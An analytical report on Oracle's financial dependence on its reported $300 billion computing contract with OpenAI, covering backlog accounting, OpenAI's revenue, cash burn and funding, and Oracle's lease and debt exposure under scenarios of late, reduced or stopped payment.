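# Oracle's dependence on OpenAI as a single customer

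## The OpenAI contract and its share of Oracle's backlog

Oracle is an American software company, long known for its databases, that now also builds data centres and rents out the computers inside them. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is one of its customers. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years. Oracle's total revenue in fiscal 2026, which ended on May 31, 2026, was $67.4 billion. A customer of that size brings concentration risk, the danger of relying on one buyer for a large share of revenue. The size of that risk depends first on OpenAI's actual share, which Oracle has never published.

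The two companies had worked together before. *Oracle's 1Q Earnings Highlight Cloud Gains, but Overreliance Looms* (Gergs, 2025) describes an agreement of June 2024 under which OpenAI uses Oracle's cloud to extend the capacity it gets from Microsoft. In January 2025, President Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank to build AI data centres. According to *Inside OpenAI's Scramble to Get Computing Power After Stargate Stalled* (Gardizy, 2026), the partners promised to spend $100 billion almost immediately and to start on 10 gigawatts of capacity, but a year later the joint venture had no staff. The Stargate name came to refer to capacity deals between OpenAI and individual partners, including Oracle.

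The $300 billion contract covers 4.5 gigawatts of data centre capacity, measured by the electricity the sites can draw. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Most of the payments are due in 2027 or later. Neither company has released the price per unit of computing, the yearly payment schedule, the remedies if Oracle delivers late, or what OpenAI would owe if it ended the contract early.

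Accounts of how firmly the contract binds OpenAI also differ. Analysts usually describe such contracts as non-cancellable, with the commitment fixed at signing. Nolan (2025), in *Why OpenAI's $300 billion deal with Oracle has set the 'AI bubble'*, wrote that customers can delay, renegotiate or even cancel parts of such commitments, and quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who called this deal "apparently non-binding". These accounts are partly compatible, because the parties to a non-cancellable contract can still agree to rewrite it, and a supplier whose biggest customer cannot pay has good reason to agree. Marcus's stronger claim is harder to reconcile with the way Oracle counts its contracts.

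### How a contract becomes backlog

Oracle's backlog is formally called remaining performance obligations. *Organization and Significant Accounting Policies* (2026), part of Oracle's annual report (the 10-K), defines it as "contracted revenues that had not yet been recognized". This covers money customers have paid for services they have not yet received, some unpaid invoices, and everything Oracle expects to invoice under contracts it has signed. A new data centre contract consists almost entirely of future invoices.

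Under ASC 606, the U.S. accounting standard for revenue, a company books revenue when it delivers. Oracle spreads cloud subscription revenue evenly over the contract period, starting when the customer can use the service. Suppose a customer signs for $5 billion of computing over five years, in a data center that has not been built. Oracle's backlog rises by $5 billion at signing, but its revenue does not change. The $5 billion stays in backlog until the site opens, and then $250 million moves to revenue each quarter. So a large backlog can appear years before the first chip is running, and a company can report a record backlog in a quarter when it is short of cash.

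Under ASC 606, a deal can enter the backlog only if the parties have committed themselves to enforceable terms and the seller judges it probable that it will collect what it is owed for the services it delivers. A deal that each side can drop at no cost before any work starts does not count as a contract. If the OpenAI deal is in the backlog, as nearly everyone assumes, Oracle has treated it as binding and judged OpenAI likely to pay. Management makes its own judgement about payment at the outset and needs to revisit it only when the facts change significantly, for instance when a customer's finances deteriorate.

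Customers have paid for little of Oracle's backlog in advance. At the end of May 2026, the backlog was $638 billion, and deferred revenue, the balance-sheet item for amounts that customers pay ahead of delivery, was $15.4 billion, or a little over 2% of that. Oracle has also elected an exemption that lets it leave some fees that vary with use out of the backlog, so a customer that uses more than its fixed commitment could pay more than the figure implies.

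### The share, quarter by quarter

Oracle does not break down its backlog by customer, so the usual estimate of OpenAI's share is the reported $300 billion, held fixed, divided by the total backlog at the end of each quarter.

| Quarter ended | Total backlog | Left after subtracting $300 billion | OpenAI's implied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $455 billion | $155 billion | 66% |
| November 2025 | $523 billion | $223 billion | 57% |
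| February 2026 | $553 billion | $253 billion | 54% |
| May 2026 | $638 billion | $338 billion | 47% |
| August 2026 | $664 billion | $364 billion | 45% |

The first of these totals came after Oracle signed four multi-billion-dollar contracts with three customers in one quarter. Oracle added $68 billion in the next quarter, with new commitments from Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia and others. It reported another $29 billion in the February quarter and $85 billion in the May quarter. Over the summer it booked more than $30 billion of new AI contracts (Oracle, 2026), but the backlog rose by only $26 billion because revenue is subtracted from the total as it is earned. The August 2026 figure is the latest as of early December; results for the quarter that ended on November 30 are due later in the month.

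OpenAI's implied share fell by about 21 percentage points in a year, entirely because the value of contracts outside its $300 billion more than doubled. That growth helps Oracle, since more business would remain if OpenAI dropped out. But OpenAI's commitment is the same in every row, so Oracle would still lose the same amount.

Most of the increase in backlog in the February and May quarters came from newer contracts in which the customer either paid Oracle in advance for the chips or bought the chips and supplied them to Oracle. Oracle puts up less of its own money per dollar of backlog under these contracts. Neither company has said whether the original OpenAI contract has such terms. If it doesn't, 45% understates OpenAI's share of what Oracle itself has to finance.

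### What Oracle's filings disclose about concentration

Oracle has yet to earn most of the money it expects from OpenAI, so its past revenue does not show how much it depends on the contract. Oracle's annual report for fiscal 2026 states that "No single customer accounted for 10% or more of our total revenues", and the same was true in the two previous years. Because this test covers only revenue already earned, a company can pass it even if one customer accounts for half of its future work.

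Elsewhere in the same note, Oracle says that certain large, long-term cloud contracts require it to invest heavily in data centres, and that the returns depend on customer demand and on "the ability of our key customers to meet their contractual obligations". It does not name these customers, but says that if their ability to do so changed, its margins and cash flow could suffer and it might have to reassess what the data centres are worth.

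The financial newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Oracle, Adding It Up*, searched Oracle's filings and both companies' own communications and did not find the $300 billion figure. The closest match was a filing of June 30, 2025, in which Oracle disclosed a cloud agreement that it expected to bring in more than $30 billion a year from fiscal 2028, without naming the customer. The newsletter treats the link to OpenAI as an inference, which is reasonable because the two companies have jointly announced Stargate capacity. It also quotes the risk factors in Oracle's annual report, where the company says that in some cloud infrastructure services it is "more concentrated among a number of large customers".

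### How rough the estimate is

The $300 billion figure is the weakest input. Shortly after the Journal's story, analysts at the rating agency Moody's also wrote of $300 billion in recent Oracle contracts, but the Cyprus Mail reported that they named no customers and spoke of large commitments from a small number of AI companies. The sum might therefore cover more than OpenAI. Oracle's backlog stood at $138 billion in May 2025 and grew by $317 billion in the quarter when the big contracts arrived. If OpenAI accounted for $300 billion of that growth, everything else, including the two other large customers, added only $17 billion net, which is possible but a tight fit. Part of the OpenAI total may have entered the backlog at some other date, which makes the 66% for August 2025 the least secure number in the table.

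Revenue that Oracle has already earned from OpenAI should also be subtracted from the $300 billion if it came from the same contract, though this correction is smaller. No customer accounted for 10% of Oracle's fiscal 2026 revenue, so OpenAI contributed less than $6.7 billion that year. Subtracting the full $6.7 billion would lower OpenAI's share of the May 2026 backlog from 47% to 46%.

Additional orders from OpenAI could instead raise its share, and by a larger amount. interactive investor's *Oracle spending plans make investors nervous* (2026) says the recent rise in backlog "is thought to include OpenAI", but nobody outside the two companies knows how much of the rise came from OpenAI. OpenAI would make up half of the August 2026 backlog if its orders totaled $332 billion, which is $32 billion more than the reported contract. Oracle added more than three times that $32 billion to its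 backlog in the February and May quarters combined.

The common description of OpenAI's share of the backlog as "roughly half" is fair, but it should not count as independent confirmation because it appears to come from dividing the same $300 billion by the same public totals and rounding. Early press descriptions put the share higher. In September 2025 Nolan wrote that the deal made up the bulk of the backlog, which was correct on the figures at the time but is now out of date.

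### Measured against revenue

Spread evenly over five years, the $300 billion contract comes to $60 billion a year. That is about 90% of Oracle's revenue in fiscal 2026, two-thirds of the $90 billion minimum it expects for fiscal 2027, and 27% of its $225 billion target for fiscal 2030.

The last percentage is low mainly because the target is so high. The growth is expected to come largely from renting out computing, and OpenAI would account for a larger share of that business. Morningstar's *Are we as bullish on Oracle as the market?* gives Oracle's September 2025 outlook for cloud infrastructure revenue as $144 billion in fiscal 2030, and $60 billion from OpenAI would be 42% of that. If Oracle misses its targets while OpenAI pays in full, OpenAI's share will be higher than either percentage.

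Revenue is also unlikely to be an even $60 billion a year, because data centres open one after another. If the unnamed agreement in the June 2025 filing is OpenAI's, revenue might start at around $30 billion in fiscal 2028. The other four years would have to average $67.5 billion to reach the $300 billion total. That slow start would put more of the money, and more of the uncertainty, towards the end of the decade.

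### When the backlog turns into revenue

Oracle does publish a timetable for the backlog as a whole. Of the $638 billion at the end of May 2026, it expected to recognise about 12% as revenue within twelve months, 34% in the two years after that, another 34% in the following two, and the remaining 20% later. The share expected within twelve months has since risen slightly to 13%, or about $86 billion, according to *Oracle booked $664 billion in future business* (Mark, 2026), an investment blog post that cites Oracle's quarterly filing (10-Q) for August.

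The May timetable matches Oracle's fiscal years, so OpenAI's share of the revenue due in each period can be roughly estimated. The 12% due in fiscal 2027 is about $77 billion, and little of it can come from a contract that starts in 2027. For fiscal 2028 and 2029 together, the scheduled amount is $217 billion. At $60 billion a year, OpenAI would supply $120 billion of this, or 55%, and the same share in fiscal 2030 and 2031, compared with 47% of the whole May backlog. A slower start would lower OpenAI's share in the first two years and raise it in the next two, while new contracts would lower it in both periods.

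For now, Oracle's reported revenue offers little evidence either way. If OpenAI pays even $30 billion in fiscal 2028, it will account for well over 10% of Oracle's revenue, and Oracle will have to disclose the revenue from that customer in its annual report in mid-2028. The accounting rules do not require Oracle to name the customer.

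## Whether OpenAI can pay for the computing it has ordered

OpenAI's payments to Oracle should become large in fiscal 2028, by which time OpenAI will also owe money to Microsoft, Amazon and several smaller suppliers. The sums it has agreed or announced it will spend on chips, data centres and cloud services are many times its present revenue. Oracle therefore bears a large risk that OpenAI will not pay or otherwise meet its obligations.

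### The $1.4 trillion figure

On November 6, 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In late October, he had given the same total for about 30 gigawatts of capacity. He did not publish a list of suppliers either time. The total is plausible for that much capacity, since *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, or about $1.2 trillion for 30 campuses.

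By then, OpenAI had announced four large purchases of cloud computing: $300 billion from Oracle, $250 billion from Microsoft, $38 billion from Amazon and up to $22.4 billion from CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. These add up to about $610 billion, or 44% of Altman's total. Most of the rest presumably came from agreements with chipmakers for 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, 10 gigawatts of custom Broadcom chips and 6 gigawatts of AMD chips. The cloud and chip agreements can overlap, since an Nvidia chip in an Oracle data centre could be counted in both.

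The chip agreements were also less firm. OpenAI had a letter of intent with Nvidia and a term sheet with Broadcom, which companies sign before a final contract. Only the AMD agreement was definitive, and it gave OpenAI an option on up to 160 million AMD shares, depending on how much AMD hardware it deploys. Nvidia had planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the systems were deployed, but Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) reports that this became a $30 billion equity stake, which gives OpenAI 70% less than the planned maximum.

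OpenAI's signed commitments have grown since. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a newsletter's tally of supplier filings and company announcements, puts them at $730.4 billion, counting some contracts at their maximum value. Most of the increase comes from Amazon, whose contract is now worth $138 billion. No public document shows whether OpenAI can cancel $688 billion of the total, which equals the combined value of its Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon contracts. It can partly cancel the contracts with CoreWeave and the chipmaker Cerebras that make up the other $42.4 billion. The Microsoft commitment also has no published timetable, according to 鲍 and 张 in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. That may give OpenAI some room to prioritize other suppliers in a bad year.

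### A lower target, then higher ones

In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that it was aiming to spend around $600 billion on computing by 2030. This figure covered about five years, while the earlier figure of $1.4 trillion covered eight, though many people took the change as a retreat. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, covered an increase in July. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, recounts that the Financial Times saw a company presentation from the same month with a figure of $856 billion for 2026 to 2030.

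The lowest recent estimate of OpenAI's spending on computing infrastructure is $614 billion by 2030, from Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein. He added up the deals that OpenAI and its suppliers have disclosed and assumed that every contract runs on schedule (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*).

| Date | Total | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $1.4 trillion | about eight years | Altman's public statement |
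| February 2026 | about $600 billion | to 2030 | target given to investors |
| July 2026 | $750 billion | to 2030 | press report of OpenAI's forecast |
| July 2026 | $856 billion | 2026 to 2030 | OpenAI presentation for a computing deal |
| November 2026 | $614 billion | to 2030 | Bernstein's estimate from disclosed deals |

Spread evenly over eight years, $1.4 trillion comes to $875 billion in the first five. The figure in the July presentation is within about 2% of that, so the February cut had mostly disappeared by then. Part of the rise may come from a difference in definitions. Stan points out that the February figure was for compute and the July figure was for computing power and infrastructure, which may not be the same category.

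If Bernstein's $614 billion and OpenAI's $856 billion are both roughly right, about $240 billion of OpenAI's planned spending is not yet under any disclosed contract. OpenAI could cut that spending first without breaking its agreement with Oracle.

These revisions came with no reported change in the value of the Oracle contract, which Bernstein and AIStockWire still put at $300 billion. The capacity is less clear. The $300 billion contract covers 4.5 gigawatts, but 鲍 and 张 put OpenAI's data centre contracts with Oracle at 6 gigawatts in total, most of it still under development. Most of the difference may be the first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, which the companies had agreed on earlier. Oracle and OpenAI scrapped a plan to expand that site in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Wall Street says Oracle is a buy*.

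### $50 billion or $70 billion of revenue

OpenAI is a private company, so most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from leaks. Two very different revenue figures circulated in the autumn of 2026. On September 29, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. On October 8, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told investors the figure was approaching $50 billion at the end of September. Both figures are annualised, meaning they are the latest month's or quarter's revenue multiplied up to a full year, not revenue earned over a year.

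The difference came from how sales through cloud partners are counted. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, includes those sales in its revenue. OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, as Dina (2026) explains in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Investors had scaled up OpenAI's figure to make the two companies comparable, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which summarizes the Financial Times story.

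Suppose a business pays a cloud partner $100 to use OpenAI's models and the partner passes on $20. The recorded revenue would be $100 under Anthropic's method and $20 under OpenAI's. If this explains the whole gap, the partners keep about $20 billion a year of customers' spending. OpenAI can't pay Oracle with that money, so $50 billion is the better base for judging what it can afford.

The quarterly results fit the lower figure. OpenAI's revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $10 billion in the third, nearly three times that of a year earlier. The third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $40 billion a year, and with growth that fast, the annual rate would be well above $40 billion by the end of the quarter.

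### Missed targets

OpenAI's growth had stalled by the end of November, with annualised revenue still at about $50 billion. That was about 20% below what OpenAI had expected internally (which implies about $62 billion), according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The Journal attributed at least part of the shortfall to the weak reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model.

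OpenAI answered that it was "rapidly growing" into an "increasingly diversified business". It said that annualised revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter and that advertising was growing quickly. The doubling is a good result, but the third quarter ended in September, so it doesn't explain the stall in October and November. But two flat months are weak evidence about the next five years.

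The Next Web describes a report from earlier in 2026 that OpenAI had missed internal targets for revenue and users, and that its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had warned colleagues the company might struggle to fund future computing contracts if growth did not pick up. Friar then said publicly that OpenAI was meeting its objectives and saw "a vertical wall of demand".

The year's revenue has since supported Friar. OpenAI now expects revenue of $35 billion for 2026, about 16% more than it had originally forecast (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, citing The Information). It could still have missed higher targets that it set during the year.

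The costs rose much faster, though. In February OpenAI expected to burn $25 billion of cash in 2026, and it now expects to burn $45 billion, even though it is getting about $5 billion more revenue than planned. The extra cash burn is a worse sign for Oracle than the missed revenue targets, because OpenAI will pay its suppliers out of whatever cash is left.

### How fast revenue would have to grow

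OpenAI's commitments of $1.4 trillion over eight years average $175 billion a year, 3.5 times its annualised revenue of $50 billion. The following growth rates are illustrations, not forecasts. If all revenue went to computing, revenue would have to grow about 28% a year to cover the total, reaching about $350 billion in the eighth year. If half went to staff, research and other expenses, revenue would have to grow about 44% a year, reaching about $900 billion.

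OpenAI's orders from Oracle alone come to $60 billion a year for five years, and that yearly amount exceeds OpenAI's entire annualised revenue. To cover the $300 billion total, OpenAI's revenue would need to grow about 31% a year if half of it went to Oracle, or about 58% a year if a quarter did. A quarter is more realistic because OpenAI has other suppliers to pay.

OpenAI plans to grow faster than any of these rates. When Altman gave the $1.4 trillion figure, he said that OpenAI would end 2025 above $20 billion in annualised revenue and reach hundreds of billions by 2030. In the July presentation, revenue rises from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or roughly 77% a year. The increase from about $20 billion to $50 billion in a year is faster than that, so Altman's answer can't be dismissed.

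OpenAI's forecast for 2027 is the hardest part of its plan to believe. The company expects $105 billion of revenue, triple the 2026 figure (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). If it enters the year at $50 billion annualised, monthly revenue would have to grow by about 11% every month to reach that total, ending the year at around $175 billion annualised. Revenue grew that fast in the third quarter, but not in October or November.

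Even if OpenAI's revenue comes in as planned, it would not cover the computing. The July presentation shows $840 billion of revenue from 2026 to 2030 and $856 billion of spending on computing and infrastructure, before any other expenses. Bernstein expects annual spending under the disclosed deals to keep rising after that and peak at $184 billion in 2031, a little over half of the revenue OpenAI forecasts for 2030. If revenue in 2031 were only half of that forecast, these deals would cost more than all of OpenAI's revenue that year.

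EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026) reports that Moerdler nevertheless sees limited contract risk for large cloud providers for now. Suppliers deliver capacity in stages and OpenAI's costs arise as sites open, so the headline totals are not due at once. He sees more risk for specialised firms with expensive financing if the shortage of computing eases. His near-term view is reasonable, but most of OpenAI's payments to Oracle are due later.

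### Who could supply the missing money

OpenAI raised $122 billion from private investors in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Its current round is much smaller and is going badly. Since September, OpenAI has lowered both the amount it wants to raise and the valuation, and it now seeks up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. It had completed the first $11 billion by early November, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and has since given investors more time for the rest.

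A share listing could bring in far more. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June, but in September Altman ruled out listing in 2026, citing concerns about AI safety. The company is now aiming for the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). Anthropic raised more than $100 billion when it listed in November 2026, so the market can absorb a sale of that size.

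Anthropic's finances, however, are much stronger than OpenAI's. It had an operating loss of $567 million on about $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter. OpenAI's operating loss was about $13.5 billion, including share-based pay, on $10 billion of revenue. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless investor sentiment improves. OpenAI could still raise the money at a lower valuation, but existing shareholders would have to give up more of the company.

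OpenAI can borrow, but doing so is expensive because it has no credit rating from the major agencies. Its suppliers already do much of the borrowing for it. They build the data centres and OpenAI pays as it uses them, so, as Stan notes, OpenAI's projected cash burn could fall while its computing bill rose. This only postpones the problem, because the suppliers need OpenAI's payments to recover their spending. They are also running short of cash. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the combined capital expenditure of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will exceed their operating cash flow for the first time in 2026.

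In November 2025, Friar said at a Wall Street Journal event that a federal "backstop" could help finance AI chips. She wrote the same day that OpenAI was not seeking one and that the word had muddied her point. Altman then said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. He did say that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories in the United States. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, also ruled out a federal bailout for AI, so Oracle's investors have little reason to count on one.

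Altman also suggested in November 2025 that OpenAI might sell computing capacity directly to other companies. There was still a market for it in September 2026, when OpenAI considered itself very short of computing and Nvidia's chief executive put supply at about 70% of demand. Reselling would help most if OpenAI had ordered too much while other companies were still short. It would help much less if demand for AI weakened generally, because OpenAI's competitors would also have spare capacity and prices would fall.

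### How long the money lasts

The best-known outside estimate of the shortfall comes from the bank HSBC, whose analysts calculated in November 2025 that OpenAI would need another $207 billion by 2030, even if it had about 3 billion users by then and a tenth of them paid. They put its bill for rented computing at $792 billion from late 2025 to 2030. The $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March 2026 would cover more than half of the $207 billion.

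OpenAI's July presentation allows a more current estimate. It projects negative free cash flow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, so the projection already includes what OpenAI expects to pay its suppliers. Subtracting the $45 billion that OpenAI now expects to burn in 2026 leaves $233 billion for 2027 to 2030. Someone familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is available to spend, OpenAI needs to find about $100 billion more by the end of 2030, roughly the size of Anthropic's listing.

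OpenAI would not need that money immediately. It expects to burn $40 billion in 2027, which would leave it with about $90 billion. The remaining $193 billion of projected burn averages $64 billion a year from 2028 to 2030, so the cash would run out around the middle of 2029. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030* cites an earlier date from the Financial Times, which reported in September that OpenAI was on track to use up the March money by 2028. An earlier date is plausible because the $278 billion projection predates the latest increase in spending.

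These estimates depend heavily on revenue. OpenAI is reportedly missing its current revenue target by 20%. If its revenue from 2027 to 2030 fell short of plan by the same margin, it would take in about $160 billion less and, without savings elsewhere, would have to raise about $260 billion instead of about $100 billion. The increase would probably be smaller, because some costs would fall along with revenue and OpenAI could drop computing plans that it has not yet signed for. But it would still have to ask investors for more money just after missing its revenue plan.

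OpenAI's present cash would run out at about the end of May 2029, with $200 billion of its Oracle contract still to pay. It will have paid Oracle a little under $100 billion by then if its payments start at $30 billion in fiscal 2028 and average $67.5 billion a year after that.

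## What Oracle would lose if OpenAI paid late, paid less or stopped paying

If OpenAI missed a payment, Oracle would still have to pay its own bills. Oracle commits to a building, fills it with chips and switches it on before OpenAI owes anything, and most of those costs continue whether or not a customer pays.

### What Oracle pays first

Oracle promises to rent a site before it is built, and the developer uses that promise to borrow the construction money. Oracle's promise to rent Project Jupiter, a Stargate campus in New Mexico, helped the developers borrow some $18 billion from about 20 banks, according to Peck (2026), in *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight*. Ehsan (2026), in *Oracle to Face Bondholders Who Say It Hid Its OpenAI Risk*, mentions another $38 billion of loans for data centres in Texas and Wisconsin that support the OpenAI contract. The lenders rely mainly on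 Oracle's credit because OpenAI has no credit rating. Dubitsky (2026), in *AI Patient Zero*, a newsletter article that is very critical of Oracle, describes OpenAI as "essentially renting Oracle's investment-grade rating".

Oracle then has to equip the building. Its capital expenditure reached $28.5 billion in the quarter to August 2026, up from $8.5 billion a year earlier (Wheatley, 2026, *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*). Once the machines work, the customer checks and accepts them, which now takes only 24 hours, according to 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese account of Oracle's September 2026 earnings call. Oracle starts to book revenue only after the customer accepts the machines. Its standard terms usually give customers 30 days to pay an invoice, but OpenAI's terms are not public.

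| Cost | If OpenAI stops paying |
|---|---|
| Rent | Continues to the end of the lease |
| Interest and repayments on Oracle's borrowing | Continue |
| Chips already installed | The cash is gone, and yearly depreciation still reduces profit |
| Electricity | Falls with use, except for fixed power commitments |
| Chips not yet ordered | Oracle can postpone or drop them |

At the end of May 2026, Oracle had $13 billion of unconditional purchase obligations, mostly for power, according to a report by the rating agency S&P that the marketing news site PPC Land summarised.

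### Long leases and short contracts

Rent is the longest-lasting cost. By the end of May 2026 Oracle had signed about $260 billion of data centre leases that had not yet begun, and S&P expected them to start between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2029. CreditSights' *Oracle Lease Commits* traces most of the growth to the three months to November 2025, when the total rose from $100 billion to $248 billion and the OpenAI contract became public. The leases in the $248 billion total run for 15 to 19 years, according to an Oracle filing quoted by TechRadar.

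Oracle's customers commit for much less time. Andrew Chang, an analyst at S&P, said their contracts last up to five years and called the mismatch an "absolutely key risk", Ranganathan reports in *Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*.

Spread evenly and without discounting, the $260 billion of rent comes to about $14 billion a year over 19 years, or $17 billion a year over 15. That is roughly half of the $32 billion in cash that Oracle's operations produced in fiscal 2026. If five-year customer contracts started on the same day as the leases, they would cover the first $68 billion to $87 billion of rent, and the other $173 billion to $192 billion would fall due after those contracts ended. The actual payments will be less even because the leases start at different times.

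Oracle therefore needs three consecutive five-year contracts to cover a 15-year building lease, and probably new chips along the way. It would face this problem even if OpenAI paid every invoice on time but did not renew.

Neither company publishes how much of the $260 billion is for OpenAI. 卜's *甲骨文的AI焦虑* cites Bloomberg data showing that six technology companies had committed $850 billion to leases that had not yet begun. Oracle had the largest share, mainly because of OpenAI. If OpenAI's part of the $260 billion matched its 47% share of the May backlog, it would be about $122 billion, or $6 billion to $8 billion a year. That is only an illustration, and the real share could well be higher.

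Oracle also has fewer ways to raise money from its leased data centres than an owner would. David Gonzales, an analyst at Moody's, told Ranganathan that a company cannot sell leased data centres or borrow against them.

### If the money comes late

Delay is the mildest case. The total backlog stays the same and the revenue arrives later, but Oracle still has to pay rent and interest in the meantime. If OpenAI were using $60 billion of computing a year, each month of unpaid bills would leave Oracle $5 billion short. Oracle had $31.9 billion of cash and marketable securities at the end of May 2026, so six months of unpaid bills would use up nearly all of it. Oracle would then have to borrow more or cut spending. If Oracle no longer thought OpenAI would probably pay, it would also have to stop booking revenue from the contract in the normal way.

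OpenAI's payments could also be delayed if a data centre opens late, because OpenAI has no reason to pay for a site that isn't open. Alex Haissl, an analyst at Rothschild & Co Redburn, told Ranganathan that investors still assume the data centres will open on time. Project Jupiter might not. In September 2026 Oracle cited possible delays in securing power when it sent the project's developer, a unit of the asset manager Blue Owl, a force majeure notice. Such a notice invokes a clause that excuses a party when events outside its control interfere with its obligations. Oracle wanted to be able to put off payments if the site did not open in 2028 as planned.

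The notice does not release Oracle from the lease. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Oracle cannot terminate it under any circumstances and is responsible for the project's debt costs, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026). The same person said the contract made Oracle responsible for securing power, which makes a force majeure claim harder to argue. Oracle says the project remains on schedule, and Blue Owl says its financial commitments have not changed.

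A delay lets Oracle pay the lower development-period rent for longer. Blue Owl has about $3 billion of its own money in the project and earns 9% a year on it, rising to about 11% on completion, a difference of about $60 million a year. The campus is designed for 2.45 gigawatts, which would bring in about $33 billion a year at the average price in the OpenAI contract. A full year's delay to the whole campus would postpone about 500 times as much revenue as Oracle would save on the part of the rent that covers Blue Owl's return.

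In practice the whole campus would not be late at once. Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, told analysts on September 10 that large sites open in stages and that Oracle is building in many places. He also said that the sites in New Mexico and Wisconsin would have no effect on Oracle's forecasts for fiscal 2027. This offers only limited reassurance, because fiscal 2027 ends in May 2027 and Project Jupiter was not due to open until 2028.

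Jackson Ader, an analyst at KeyBanc, told Barron's that investors feared Oracle would take longer to turn its backlog into revenue. He thought such problems might spread to other cloud companies but would hurt Oracle more because it has less cash (quoted in Wheatley). OpenAI's large payments are due in the same years that the leases begin, so a delay could force Oracle to borrow at a bad time, even if it eventually received all the revenue.

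### If OpenAI negotiates a smaller or cheaper contract

OpenAI could ask for fewer gigawatts, a lower price or more years to pay. Nolan raised this possibility when the contract became public, and Oracle might well agree to such a request.

Oracle has given investors an example of an AI data centre project with a 35% gross margin, meaning that it spends $65 of every $100 in revenue on delivering the service. If those costs are fixed, cutting the price by 35% or leaving 35% of the capacity idle would eliminate the gross profit. Oracle has not published its margin on the OpenAI contract, but a 35% margin on $60 billion of annual revenue would mean $39 billion of costs and $21 billion of gross profit.

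| Outcome | Revenue per year | Gross profit per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pays in full | $60 billion | $21 billion |
| Price falls by 20% | $48 billion | $9 billion |
| Price falls by 35%, or 35% of capacity is idle | $39 billion | zero |
| Same $300 billion over eight years, with all capacity kept ready | $37.5 billion | −$1.5 billion |
| OpenAI leaves and Oracle re-lets half at the old price | $30 billion | −$9 billion |
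| OpenAI leaves and Oracle re-lets nothing | zero | −$39 billion |

These figures slightly overstate the damage from idle capacity, because idle chips use less electricity. Part of the $39 billion is also depreciation, which uses no new cash. But gross profit leaves out interest, so Oracle would start losing money on the contract before the price fell by 35%.

The table also shows why Oracle might accept a price cut. Losing 20% of the revenue would eliminate more than half of its gross profit, but an empty building would be much worse. Oracle could absorb a cut in capacity more easily than a cut in price if other customers wanted the space.

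Changes in Oracle's backlog could be a poor guide to the harm. Cutting the contract by a third would take $100 billion out of the August backlog of $664 billion and lower OpenAI's share from 45% to 35%, so Oracle would look less dependent on OpenAI while losing revenue. If OpenAI instead paid the full amount over eight years, the backlog would not change. In either case, Oracle would have the same debt and less income each year to repay it.

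The scrapped expansion at Abilene, the best-known change to an OpenAI site so far, was much milder because the original campus went ahead. By September, Oracle had delivered six of the campus's eight buildings, or 75% of the capacity, and OpenAI had trained its GPT-6 Astra model there. If Oracle had not yet signed a lease for the expansion, dropping it would have cost little. A similar change at a site with a signed lease and installed chips would cost far more.

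Funding for a site can also fall through. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Blue Owl had backed out of funding a $10 billion Oracle data centre for OpenAI because of concerns about Oracle's spending and debt. Blue Owl denied that Oracle's debt was the reason.

### If OpenAI stops paying

If OpenAI defaulted, Oracle would have to remove from its backlog any revenue it no longer expected from OpenAI. That could be up to $200 billion if OpenAI's cash ran out at the end of May 2029. By then, all the leases would have begun if they kept to schedule, but Oracle would have paid only a few years of rent. Even if every lease had started in June 2026, Oracle would still owe more than $200 billion in rent, counting the leases for all its customers. It would also still owe the money it had borrowed for chips, and might have to write down the chips' value.

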